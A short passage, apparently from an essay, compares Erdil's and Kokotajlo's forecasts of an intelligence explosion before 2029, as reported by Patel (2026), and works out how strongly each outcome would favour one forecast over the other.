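The next few years should provide a clearer test of speed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts about 20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts more than 50% on it. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. An explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1, and the lack of one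 would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1.
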